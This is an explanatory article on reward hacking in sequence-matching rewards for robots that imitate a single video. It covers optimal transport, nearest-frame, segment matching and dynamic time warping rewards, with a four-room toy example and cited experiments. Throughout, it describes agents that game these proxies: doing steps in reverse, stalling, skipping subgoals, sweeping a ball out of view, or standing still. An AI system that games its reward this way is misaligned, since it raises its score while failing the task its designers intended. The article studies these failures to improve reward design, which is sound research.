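# Reward hacking in sequence-matching rewards: what cumulative bonuses and soft alignment do to an agent's incentives

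## How does a demonstration become a reward, and what counts as hacking it?

A sequence-matching reward is used to train a robot, or any other agent that learns by trial and error, to reproduce a recorded demonstration. It scores how closely the agent's behaviour matches the recording, and training pushes the agent towards whatever raises the score. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but the agent still does not complete the task.

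In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated robot arm one video in which the arm grasps a stick and then pushes a water bottle with it. One of their agents learned to push the bottle directly, without the stick. By their account, the arm already looked close to the stick at the start, so the agent could earn partial credit for the early frames without gripping anything, and high credit for the later ones. Whether this counts as reward hacking or something milder depends on how the terms are defined.

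### The agent, the return and the missing actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a series of time steps. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, a trajectory is the record of what happened in it, and a policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy's value is its average return.

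The discount factor sets how much weight future rewards get. Huey and colleagues use 0.9 for their robot arm and 0.99 for a simulated humanoid. A reward fifty steps away keeps about half of one per cent of its value at 0.9 and about 60 per cent at 0.99. An agent choosing between a small reward now and a large one at the end of the task may therefore choose differently in the two settings, even if the reward formula is the same.

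Writing a reward by hand for a task with several stages is slow. A video of the task is easier to get, but it shows only where the arm went, not the joint torques that moved it. Behaviour cloning, the most direct way to copy a demonstrator, needs those actions because it fits a policy to recorded pairs of states and actions. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of imitation from states alone, describes further problems. A cloned policy that makes a small error drifts into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where its errors grow. Many demonstrations would help with this, but a single one hardly can. A slow robot also cannot repeat the actions of a fast one, even if it knows them. An inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that leads from one state to the next, could be used to estimate the missing actions, but the drift would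 remain.

So the agent has to find its own actions by trial and error, and for that it needs a reward computed from the video. This reward is a proxy for success at the task, which nobody has specified. Huey and colleagues treat the problem as inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward from observed behaviour. Burnwal and colleagues call that problem ill-defined, since many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A sequence-matching reward does not remove this ambiguity. Its designer picks one formula in advance, and the agent then discovers what other behaviour the formula rewards.

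### From frames to a reward at each step

The computation starts with two sets of images, the frames of the demonstration and the frames of the agent's own episode. A neural network called the encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and similar scenes are supposed to have embeddings that are close together. For the robot arm, Huey and colleagues use ResNet50, a standard network pretrained to recognise objects in photographs, and measure the distance between two embeddings by the angle between them.

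The distances go into a distance matrix, with one row for each agent frame and one column for each demonstration frame. Entry D(t, j) is the distance between the agent's frame at step t and frame j of the demonstration. All later steps use only this matrix, so the reward can't reflect anything the encoder misses.

Next comes an alignment, a rule that decides which agent frames to compare with which demonstration frames. It assigns a weight m(t, j) to every cell of the table, usually so as to make the total weighted distance small. The reward at step t is then the weighted distance in that row with a minus sign in front:

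r(t) = − Σ_j m(t, j) · D(t, j)

An agent frame earns a reward of zero, the maximum, if it matches its assigned demonstration frame exactly, and a negative reward otherwise. Because this kind of alignment depends on the whole trajectory, the rewards can be computed only after the episode ends, and changing a late frame can change the reward for an early one.

*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of alignment as an effective way to generate a proxy reward from one or a few expert videos. The designs differ mainly in how they set the weights. Optimal transport ignores the order of the frames, dynamic time warping keeps it, and soft versions of time warping blend many alignments. *Time Your Rewards* (Wang, Huey and colleagues) proposes adding a cumulative bonus to reduce reward hacking.

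Other methods skip the alignment and train a model to estimate progress. *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns from the distance in time between video frames. Its evaluation used 100 expert demonstrations for training and another 100 for testing, which is far more data than one video. A model trained only on successes may also overrate the failures that occur once an agent starts to explore.

### Four rooms in a ring

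The designs are easier to compare in a toy case with four rooms, numbered 0 to 3, arranged in a ring so that room 0 is next to rooms 1 and 3. The demonstration visits rooms 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order, with one frame per room. The agent starts in room 0 and has eight time steps. After each, it may stay or move to a neighbouring room. The distance between two rooms is the fewest moves needed to get from one to the other.

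| Agent is in | Distance to frame 0 | Distance to frame 1 | Distance to frame 2 | Distance to frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Room 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Room 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Room 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The distance matrix of any trajectory is a stack of eight such rows. If an agent steps from room 0 into room 3 and stays there, its matrix contains the first row once and the last row seven times.

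The intended task is to pass through the rooms in the demonstrated order, reach room 3 as quickly as possible, and stay there. Six trajectories cover the behaviours of interest.

| Name | Rooms at steps 1 to 8 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Finisher | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | completes the task at once and stays |
| Late finisher | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | waits in room 1, completes the task at the last step |
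| Staller | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | waits in room 1 and never goes on |
| Skipper | 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | takes the short way to room 3, misses rooms 1 and 2 |
| Reverser | 0, 0, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | visits every room, the wrong way round |
| Circler | 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3 | completes the sequence, leaves, and repeats it |

Every room these agents enter also appears in the demonstration, so each row of each distance matrix contains a zero. If we look at each frame on its own, the reverser is as close to the demonstration as the finisher is. The reverser's and circler's trajectories contain the same eight frames, two from each room, in different orders.

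### Order, coverage and pace

Huey and colleagues treat each demonstration frame as a subgoal and want a sequence-matching reward to have two properties, which they call subgoal ordering and subgoal coverage. Ordering means that a trajectory that completes the subgoals in the right order should earn a higher cumulative reward than one that completes them in the wrong order. Coverage means that completing more subgoals should earn more than completing fewer. In the ring, the finisher should therefore earn more than the reverser, because of ordering, and more than the staller, because of coverage.

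These two requirements are modest. They don't determine whether the finisher or the late finisher should score higher, since both cover everything in order. They also don't rank the staller, which covers half the rooms in the right order, against the reverser, which covers all of them in the wrong order. A reward could meet both requirements and still leave an agent free to dawdle or to walk away from room 3 after reaching it.

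At the fifth step the finisher and the skipper are both in room 3, and the current frame is the same for both, although only the finisher has done the task. A reward that depends only on the present state and action is called Markov, and most reinforcement learning theory assumes one. The true reward for a task with an order depends on the history of the trajectory, and Huey and colleagues argue that no combination of single-frame scores can reproduce it. The reward would be Markov again if the state included a list of the rooms already visited, but a robot learning from video has no such list. For the robot arm, Huey and colleagues instead give the policy the fraction of the episode that has passed. This helps somewhat in predicting the reward, but it doesn't show which subgoals the agent has missed.

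The other complication is temporal misalignment, a difference in timing between demonstration and agent. It arises whenever the demonstrator pauses, hurries through a stretch, or has a body that moves at a different speed from the agent's. The ring example has some, since the demonstration lasts four frames and the agent's episode lasts eight steps. Huey and colleagues create it deliberately. In their main robot-arm test, they keep the first fifth of each demonstration at its original speed and speed up the rest by a factor of five to ten. In a further test, they cut demonstrations into five segments and change the speed of either one or three, making them two to ten times faster or two to six times slower. A good reward should tolerate these differences because the task is the same at any speed, but a reward that tolerates pauses in the demonstration can easily end up tolerating pauses by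 the agent too.

### What counts as reward hacking

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J for the value of a policy. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2, so the proxy and true reward form a hackable pair. If the proxy counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, no set of clean rooms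 scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

The definition is very strict once randomised policies are allowed. A policy can flip a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose between the best and the worst policy. If some third policy has the same true value as a coin that picks the best policy 30 per cent of the time, and the same proxy value as a coin that picks it 60 per cent of the time, then a 45 per cent coin has a higher true value than the third policy but a lower proxy value, so the two rewards are hackable. To be unhackable, the proxy must place every policy at the same point between worst and best as the true reward does, unless one of the rewards is constant and so useless. Skalse and colleagues restrict their results to Markov rewards, which sequence-matching rewards generally are not. But the coin argument needs only that the value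 of a coin flip is the weighted average of the two policies' values, which also holds for a return computed from a whole trajectory.

Almost every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable on the full set of policies, so hackability on that set does little to distinguish one design from another. The results for finite sets are more useful. Skalse and colleagues prove that on a finite set of policies, a proxy can differ non-trivially from the true reward and still be unhackable. The six trajectories in the ring are a finite set, so we can ask which designs rank them acceptably. A proxy that scored the finisher and the reverser equally would violate subgoal ordering, but the two trajectories would not form a hackable pair, because the definition requires a strict reversal. Such a proxy would give the agent no reason either to go the wrong way round or to avoid doing so.

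Hackability is also far from a guarantee of hacking, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that it does not show whether the policy that training produces is any good. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the older definition too restrictive and offer one based on outcomes. A proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving. For example, average vehicle speed correlates with short commutes under normal driving. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved, so a merely mediocre result does not count.

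That threshold works well when training starts from a competent policy, but poorly when a robot starts from nothing. An untrained arm almost never succeeds, so a true reward that counts successful steps starts at about zero and can hardly fall. By this test, neither the robot that ignored the stick nor the staller hacked its reward. For single-video training, a broader definition seems better, in which reward hacking means raising the return on the proxy while failing at, or getting worse at, the intended task. The late finisher is slow, but it isn't reward hacking under this definition.

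Two other kinds of failure look similar from outside. An agent may fail to learn, in which case its proxy return stays low too. Or it may settle on a poor optimum, a behaviour that small changes do not improve although a better one exists elsewhere. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show how this second failure can happen even with a perfectly accurate reward. They study policy gradient, a common training method, in a simplified model of language-model training. In the simplest version, the push towards an output is its probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose a mediocre output has probability 0.30 and reward 0.5, the best output has probability 0.01 and reward 1, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is then 0.16. The push towards the mediocre output is 0.30 × 0.34, or about 0.10, while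 the push towards the best one is 0.01 × 0.84, or about 0.008. The first is about twelve times as strong, and Shang and colleagues prove that training can remain at the mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time. The robots discussed here learn with other algorithms, so this result is a parallel but does not explain their behaviour.

Scoring both the intended and the learned behaviour with the proxy is a practical way to separate the cases. If the intended behaviour scores higher, the search got stuck, and a better starting point or more exploration may be enough. If it scores lower, the reward is at fault, and a stronger learner will only exploit it more reliably. Huey and colleagues call the stick-and-bottle result a local minimum, which attributes it to the search, and they correct it by changing the initial policy. But Skalse and colleagues note that known examples of hacking are not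 always optimal under the proxy. The robot's behaviour can be described as both a stuck search and hacking, because partial credit for a stick it never held kept it stuck.

The exploits in the ring all come from the scoring rule. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes such flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, where the scoring may be reasonable but the agent exploits a bug in the simulator. It describes the boundary between the two as fuzzy. Fixing a bug requires repairing the environment, while fixing a flawed reward requires a new scoring rule.

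### The simulated tasks

Most of the robot evidence comes from two simulators. One is Meta-world, a collection of manipulation tasks for a robot arm. Huey and colleagues use ten of these tasks. They class two as easy (pressing a button and closing a door), five as medium (opening a door, opening a window, pulling a lever, inserting a block into a hole and pushing a cylinder to a target), and three as hard (putting a ball through a hoop, pushing a bottle with a stick and locking a door). The demonstrations come from hand-written policies included with the simulator. Training lasts one million steps, in episodes of 125 or 175 steps.

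Meta-world results are reported as expert-normalised return. The simulator marks each time step as a success or not, and the agent's total successes are divided by the expert's total over the same number of steps. A score of 1 matches the expert, a higher score means the agent succeeded sooner or stayed successful for longer, and an agent that succeeds only at the very end scores close to 0.

The second simulator, Humanoid-v4, contains a human-shaped figure that falls over easily. Huey and colleagues train it to stand and move its arms into one of four poses: left arm up, right arm up, both arms out, or both arms down. No expert exists for these tasks, so they render a ten-frame video that blends the starting pose into the final one. The unstable figure cannot follow this motion at the same speed. A step counts as successful if the torso is high enough and the arm joints are close enough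 to the target pose, and the return is the number of successful steps out of 120. During training, the agent earns a reward for staying upright in addition to the reward for matching the video.

Neither score measures how the agent completed the task. In Meta-world, the objects largely determine the order of the steps, since a gripper must reach a door before it can pull it open. In Humanoid-v4, an agent that reached the final pose by a different route from the demonstration and held it would get a full score. A high return in these experiments is therefore good evidence that the agent completed the task, but weaker evidence that it followed the demonstration.

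## What can an agent get away with when frames are matched without regard to order?

The simplest way to compare an episode with a demonstration is to treat each as an unordered collection of frames. Optimal transport (OT), a common source of rewards for robots that learn from video, works this way. A cruder method compares each agent frame with the closest demonstration frame. Under either method, an agent can do the steps in the wrong order without losing reward, and each method also has its own weaknesses.

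### The optimal transport reward

The usual picture of OT is a pile of sand that someone must reshape into another pile with the least work, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by the distance it travels. Here one pile is the agent's episode and the other is the demonstration. If the episode has T frames, each holds 1/T of the sand. If the demonstration has N frames, each must end up with 1/N. The distance matrix D gives the length of every possible move, and the weight m(t, j) is the amount that goes from agent frame t to demonstration frame j. OT looks for the non-negative weights that

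minimise Σ_t Σ_j m(t, j) · D(t, j) − ε · H(m)

subject to Σ_j m(t, j) = 1/T for every agent frame t, and Σ_t m(t, j) = 1/N for every demonstration frame j.

The entropy of the weights, H(m) = −Σ_t Σ_j m(t, j) · log m(t, j), grows as they spread over more cells. The number ε sets how much the entropy counts. At ε = 0, only the distances matter. A positive ε spreads the weights more widely and lets a fast iterative method, the Sinkhorn algorithm, solve the problem. It also changes the agent's incentives somewhat, but the matching still ignores the order of the frames. Huey and colleagues set ε to 1 for their robot arm and to 0 for their humanoid.

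The reward formula from the previous section then uses the best weights, m*, so the reward for the agent's frame at step t is the negative of that frame's share of the total distance.

Neither constraint depends on when a frame occurs. If we shuffle the agent's frames, the rows of the distance matrix move with them. Moving the rows of m* in the same way keeps both constraints satisfied and the total unchanged, so every frame keeps its reward wherever it sits in the episode. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this representation a bag of states because it records which states occurred but not when. Discounting makes a frame's position matter a little, since a badly matched frame lowers the return less if it comes late, but this effect is unrelated to the order of the demonstration.

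### Why the wrong order can win

In the four-room example, each of the eight agent frames has weight 1/8 and each of the four demonstration frames has weight 1/4, so each room in the demonstration must be matched with exactly two of the agent's steps. The reverser (0, 0, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1) spends two steps in each room, so with ε = 0 its cost is zero, the best possible.

The finisher (0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) spends one step in each of rooms 0, 1 and 2, and five in room 3. OT has to match the three surplus steps in room 3 with the demonstration's frames of rooms 0, 1 and 2, at distances of 1, 2 and 1. The total is (1 + 2 + 1) × 1/8 = 0.5. The finisher therefore scores worse than the agent that went round the wrong way, even though it did the task as fast as possible.

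The reverser has a higher return than the finisher at any positive discount factor, because the reverser earns zero at every step and the finisher earns a negative reward at one or more steps. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, these two trajectories form a hackable pair.

The column constraint causes this reversal because it assigns each demonstration frame an equal share of the agent's time, so OT rewards spending equal time in each room. An agent that walks the right way at half speed (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3) also has a transport cost of zero. OT therefore scores the right and wrong orders equally when the pace is the same, and scores the wrong order higher when the correct agent is quick.

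The same constraint gives some protection against skipping and stalling. The skipper and the staller each have a transport cost of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for the finisher, because each leaves two rooms unvisited. But an agent that spends two steps in room 0, two in room 1 and the last four in room 2 has a cost of only 0.25, even though it never reaches room 3. Its cost is low because only two of its steps are surplus, each at distance 1. OT can therefore fail to enforce subgoal coverage as well as subgoal ordering.

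Huey and colleagues give a similar example in a grid world (Counterexample 3.1), where distance is the number of horizontal and vertical moves between two positions. The demonstration moves clockwise and can cross several cells in a step. One agent follows it clockwise, and another moves counter-clockwise and reaches the subgoals in reverse, but both receive the same OT reward. Huey and colleagues claim only that such an environment exists, and a tie alone gives the agent no reason to choose the wrong order. In the ring example, a small difference in pace is enough to turn the tie into a preference.

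### What order-blindness costs a robot

Huey and colleagues trained agents with optimal transport (OT) on ten robot-arm tasks, using demonstrations sped up after the first fifth. The agents' expert-normalised return averaged 0.04 across the tasks, and their best result was 0.19, for opening a window. Huey and colleagues also show a matching in which OT pairs late demonstration frames with early agent frames, and they report that the resulting agents learned undesirable behaviour.

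Ignoring order explains only part of this failure. The uneven speed of the demonstrations also conflicts with the equal-time requirement, and the return penalises slow agents. TemporalOT, which matches only frames at nearly the same point in the two sequences, reached just 0.11 on the same demonstrations, so most of the shortfall remained even after a timing constraint had removed much of the freedom to match out of order.

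The OT reward in these tests also took some account of order. According to Zhu and colleagues, order can enter through the objects that OT matches, the distance between them, or the set of allowed matchings. Huey and colleagues used the distance in their robot-arm tests. For all the alignment methods they compared, they replaced the distance between two frames with the average over three successive pairs of frames, starting with those two. Moving backwards through a stretch of the demonstration then lowers the reward, because the following frames no longer match. But a three-frame window captures only the local direction of movement, not whether the arm picked up the stick fifty steps earlier.

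### Two simpler rules

The constraint on the columns also keeps the OT reward from being trivial, which becomes clear if we remove it. Each agent frame can then go to the closest demonstration frame, however many others have already gone there:

r(t) = − min_j D(t, j)

The nearest-frame reward matches frames without regard to order. In the ring, it is zero at every step for all six trajectories and for an agent that never leaves room 0, so the agent can't learn anything from it.

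*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025, revised 2026) studies this rule and a timed version called segment matching. Segment matching divides the demonstration into as many consecutive segments as the agent has steps, and compares the agent's frame at step t only with the closest frame in segment t. If the demonstration is shorter than the episode, each of its frames is matched to one step, and the final frame is also matched to all remaining steps. Segment matching needs no optimisation, but it assumes that the agent and expert move at about the same speed.

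In the ring, segment matching compares the agent with the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, which is exactly what the finisher does. The table gives the average undiscounted cost per step under each rule, so lower is better.

| Trajectory | OT, ε = 0 | Nearest frame | Segment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finisher | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Late finisher | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Staller | 0.875 | 0 | 1.375 |
| Skipper | 0.875 | 0 | 0.375 |
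| Reverser | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circler | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Segment matching correctly ranks the finisher first, but it ranks the skipper second, ahead of the late finisher. The skipper misses two rooms but is in room 3 for all the later steps, while the late finisher visits every room in order but loses reward for being behind schedule. The fixed timetable therefore solves the ordering problem for an agent that keeps pace, but it can reward an agent that falls behind less than one that skips rooms.

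### Offline learning hides the problem

Dong and colleagues compared four reward rules (nearest frame, segment matching, OT and TemporalOT) on 32 benchmarks. In the 23 offline benchmarks, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, with rewards assigned by the rule under test. In the nine online ones, a robot arm in Meta-world learns from scratch, using trajectories it collects itself.

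For the main offline tests, Dong and colleagues used the best trajectory in each dataset as the demonstration and removed the true rewards from the rest. They then trained agents with IQL and ReBRAC, two standard offline learning algorithms. The online agents had two expert demonstrations per task and trained for one million steps. The table shows total scores, with the locomotion column summing nine datasets of simulated running and hopping and the maze column summing six. The robot-arm column sums percentage success rates over nine tasks, so its maximum is 900.

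| Reward | Locomotion (IQL) | Maze (IQL) | Locomotion (ReBRAC) | Robot arm, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest frame | 679 | 404 | 758 | 0 |
| OT | 662 | 385 | 752 | 392 |
| Segment matching | 709 | 384 | 759 | 413 |
| TemporalOT | 695 | 383 | 759 | 450 |
| True task reward | 709 | 390 | 796 | 188 |

Order makes little difference offline. The nearest-frame reward has the highest maze score, even above the true reward, and with ReBRAC the four rules come within one per cent of each other on locomotion. However, Dong and colleagues chose the best ReBRAC settings for each rule and dataset, which someone without access to the true score could not do. With default settings, the nearest-frame reward came first, at 748, while segment matching fell to 680, mainly because its score collapsed on one dataset.

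The reward is useless in the ring but most likely works here because the recorded data contain few of the exploits. Offline algorithms discourage the agent from straying far from the recorded behaviour, so if nobody in the dataset stood still at the starting line, the agent has little opportunity to learn to do so. The tasks also help, because running is a repeated cycle rather than a list of subgoals. The states in these datasets include velocities, so a runner going backwards does not match one going forwards.

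Dong and colleagues also give a theorem that bounds how much better a policy trained on OT rewards can be than one trained on nearest-frame rewards. They argue that the bound is small when the data are mostly poor or mostly expert, or when the learning algorithm is strong. But the theorem measures policies by their OT reward, and both rewards ignore order. It helps explain why OT matching adds little to nearest-frame matching, but it does not explain why order matters so little.

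The advantage of offline data weakens as the number of demonstrations grows. When Dong and colleagues increased it from one to as many as twenty, scores under OT and the nearest-frame reward declined, while TemporalOT and segment matching held up. Each extra demonstration adds frames that an agent might match at the wrong moment, and a reward that ignores order cannot exclude those matches.

### Online learning exposes it, but only partly

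When the robot arm had to collect its own data, the nearest-frame reward produced no successes on any task. Dong and colleagues explain that such a reward can give high credit to states from the wrong phase of a task, such as the starting position. An arm that hardly moves stays close to the first frame of the demonstration, so it earns nearly the maximum reward at every step.

In their summary, they conclude more broadly that the absence of temporal constraints "consistently entails little or no learning progress" online. That is true of the nearest-frame reward but not of OT, which also lacks temporal constraints. OT scored 392 out of 900, an average success rate of about 44 per cent. It did more than twice as well as the true reward, which is given only on success and so gives an agent early in training almost nothing to learn from.

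OT differs from the nearest-frame rule by constraining the columns, so that each demonstration frame must be matched with its share of the episode. If an arm waits at the start, most of its frames are then matched with later parts of the demonstration, at a high transport cost. The jump from 0 to 44 per cent came with this coverage constraint, without any rule about order. Adding a timetable brought a smaller gain, to 46 per cent for segment matching, 49 per cent once Dong and colleagues had smoothed its rewards over neighbouring steps, and 50 per cent for TemporalOT.

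These gains are also uneven. Unsmoothed segment matching beat OT on all nine tasks, but on seven of them by about two percentage points at most. About three quarters of TemporalOT's advantage over OT came from two tasks on which OT's results varied widely between training runs. Tying matches to timing may therefore help mostly by making success more reliable.

OT is still not safe where order matters. The objects in Meta-world largely prevent an agent from exploiting it by performing the demonstration in reverse, but a task without such physical barriers would allow this.

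### Collecting the later rewards without the earlier steps

A robot arm can imitate the end of a task without having done the beginning. *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case in Meta-world's basketball task, where the arm must pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. An agent trained with an optimal transport (OT) reward swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved its empty gripper to the basket. The same method quickly learned to grasp the ball when the target was only the first part of the demonstration, so grasping was not the difficulty.

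The agent sometimes lifted the ball while exploring. In those episodes it earned more reward at the start, but then it dropped the ball or failed to carry it, and earned much less later. The sweeping agent followed the gripper's path to the basket and collected partial credit all the way. Suppose a clumsy lift earns 1 more at one step and 3 less fifty steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts as about 1.8, which outweighs the gain, but with a factor of 0.9 it counts as less than 0.02, so the lift looks worthwhile.

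Automatic discount scheduling follows this reasoning. Training starts with a low discount factor, so the agent focuses on the early part of the task, and the factor rises as the agent masters more of the demonstration. If the agent can follow the expert for k steps, Liu and colleagues set the factor to 0.2^(1/k), which gives a reward k steps ahead one fifth of its full weight. The factor is about 0.85 for k = 10 and 0.97 for k = 50.

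To estimate k, the scheduler finds the nearest demonstration frame for each agent frame and takes the longest strictly increasing run of those frame numbers, allowing gaps. This run has length 4 for the ring's finisher, late finisher and circler, and length 2 for the staller, skipper and reverser. The scheduler compares the agent's run with the runs between pairs of expert demonstrations, and raises k by one if the agent's is at least 90 per cent as long as the shortest of those. This measure uses order, but it controls only the discount factor and leaves the reward unchanged. Since the reverser's OT reward is perfect at every step, no discount factor gives it a reason to turn round.

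The schedule therefore helps an agent whose search is stuck. The reward correctly ranks the sweep below a trajectory that carries the ball to the basket just as the expert did, since that trajectory would match the demonstration better, but the agent has trouble getting from the sweep to that trajectory. The sweep is still reward hacking in the broad sense.

Liu and colleagues tested their adaptive schedule on nine Meta-world tasks, with ten demonstrations and eight training runs per task. It gave the highest final success rate on seven tasks and faster learning on eight. The exception was locking a door, where every method did badly. The adaptive schedule also beat constant discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99, and it generally beat schedules that raised the factor at a preset rate. The best starting weight on later rewards depended on where the hard step lay. A smaller weight helped with basketball,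 and a larger one helped with an assembly task that is hardest near the end.

The method judges progress against the agreement between two experts, so in this form it cannot work from a single video. Later comparisons provide only indirect evidence about it. Neither Huey and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues test the schedule, but both train the robot arm with a constant discount factor of 0.9, which is a crude version of the same remedy. Their OT agents still score poorly on sped-up demonstrations, which shows that a low discount factor alone does not make up for poor matching.

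### When the average of many steps is no step at all

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk from about seven seconds of recorded human walking. One of their comparison methods uses a barycentric reward (a barycentre is a weighted average). It matches the robot's last few frames with the recording, uses the OT weights to average the frames that followed the matched ones, and rewards the robot for being close to that average at its next step. The per-frame OT reward uses the weights to average distances instead.

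The robot trained for 50 million steps with no separate reward for moving forward. Its episodes began from states in the recording in one condition and from a fixed standing pose in the other. Zou and colleagues tested each policy on 1,024 episodes of at most 500 steps, or ten seconds. Under the barycentric reward, the robot stayed up for 499.3 steps on average in the first condition and for all 500 in the second, but its forward speed was 0.000 metres per second in both. Its leg joints moved through 2.5 per cent of the expert's range in the first condition and 14 per cent in the second.

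The averaging may explain this behaviour. At the start of training, the matching spread its weight over the equivalent of 218 to 240 of the 256 recorded samples. These come from every phase of a stride, so forward and backward leg swings largely cancelled out. Zou and colleagues calculate that this removed 87 to 90 per cent of the leg velocity from the target but left a forward speed of about 0.85 metres per second. The target was in effect a body gliding forward on nearly motionless legs, so a robot that stands still matches its leg motion but not its speed.

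Scoring a walking robot and a standing one with the barycentric reward would directly test whether this is reward hacking or a failure to learn, but Zou and colleagues do not report those scores. The comparison with other methods offers indirect evidence. When episodes began in mid-stride from the recording, Adversarial Motion Priors, an established method that trains a classifier to distinguish the robot's motion from the expert's, produced walking at 0.478 metres per second. Four OT rewards that did not use a fixed average as the target reached between 0.518 and 0.776 metres per second. Only the barycentric agent stood still, despite having the same training budget and starting conditions. That points to a faulty reward, and the behaviour is probably reward hacking on the broad definition.

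The evidence from the fixed pose is much weaker. The agent trained with Adversarial Motion Priors also stood still from that pose, although its reward involves no such averaging, so the barycentric agent may just have failed to discover walking. The barycentric reward is also always positive, and a fall ends the episode, so an agent earns reward just by staying upright. But Zou and colleagues' new method creates the same incentive, and its agent walked from the fixed pose at 0.338 metres per second, with 129 falls. Each result comes from a single training run, so even the clearer case needs repeating.

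## Why does a reward that respects order still pay for waiting?

Like optimal transport (OT), dynamic time warping (DTW) matches an episode with a demonstration at the lowest total distance, but its matching cannot go backwards in time. An agent that performs the demonstration in reverse therefore loses its perfect score. But DTW also lets any number of agent frames share one demonstration frame, so an agent can stand still for most of an episode without penalty. TemporalOT, which adds a timetable to OT, penalizes long waits, but it can favour an agent that is too slow to finish.

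### The alignment, one cell at a time

DTW finds a path through the distance matrix. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) lists the three rules for this path: it must run from the first pair of frames to the last, never go back in either sequence, and advance by at most one frame at a time in each. Every agent frame and every demonstration frame is therefore matched with at least one frame from the other sequence.

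A table of running totals gives the cheapest path. Let W(t, j) be the lowest cost of any path from the first pair to agent frame t and demonstration frame j. The recursion, which *Collaborative Robot Learning from Demonstrations using Hidden Markov Model State Distribution* (2018) writes out in this form, is

W(t, j) = D(t, j) + min{ W(t−1, j), W(t−1, j−1), W(t, j−1) }

The last cell holds the total cost, and tracing the choices back from it gives the path. Cells on the path have weight m(t, j) = 1, and all others have weight 0. The reward at step t is again minus the weighted distance in row t, so if the path includes several cells in that row, the reward is minus the sum of their distances. DTW costs are totals over the episode, while the OT costs in the previous section were averages per step.

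In the four-room example, the running totals for the staller (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) are as follows.

| Step | Room | W at frame 0 | W at frame 1 | W at frame 2 | W at frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The last three columns stay the same from step 2 onwards. The staller's total is 3 however long it waits, because it incurs one-time penalties of 1 for the missing room 2 and 2 for the missing room 3.

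The finisher and the late finisher both have a DTW distance of 0, the skipper has 2, the circler 4 and the reverser 6. The reverser, which had a perfect OT score, now comes last. Huey and colleagues find the same improvement in their grid world, where DTW gives the counter-clockwise agent a lower reward than the clockwise one.

The late finisher gets a perfect score because DTW tolerates pauses, which is also what makes it useful. The 2018 paper on collaborative robots, for example, uses DTW to put demonstrations of different speeds on a common time axis. Both sequences already exist in that case and can't change in response to the measure. An agent in training, however, produces one of the two sequences itself, and DTW doesn't reward it for finishing sooner.

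DTW also fails to enforce subgoal coverage here. The circler completes all four subgoals in order and then leaves room 3, while the staller completes only two, yet DTW penalizes the circler more. Some penalty for leaving is reasonable, since the task includes staying in room 3, but this penalty is larger than the one for never arriving.

### Why a learner settles into the wait

Huey and colleagues make a related point with their Counterexample 3.2. DTW does not limit how many agent frames can match one subgoal, so an agent can stay at an intermediate subgoal until the last few frames and still earn a high reward. In their grid world, an agent stuck at the second subgoal earns the same DTW reward as one that completes every subgoal.

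In the ring, the agent that stalls earns less than the one that finishes, so the two can tie only if the finishing agent also loses reward. This can happen when the demonstrator moves farther per frame than the agent can. Suppose the last two demonstration frames are four cells apart in a corridor and the agent moves one cell per step. To cross the gap, it passes through three cells that appear in neither frame, at distances of 1, 2 and 1 from the nearer one, which adds 4 to the DTW distance. Staying put also adds 4, because the agent's final frame must be matched to the last demonstration frame, four cells away. If the gap is five cells, crossing adds 6 and staying adds 5, so DTW gives the agent that stays the higher score.

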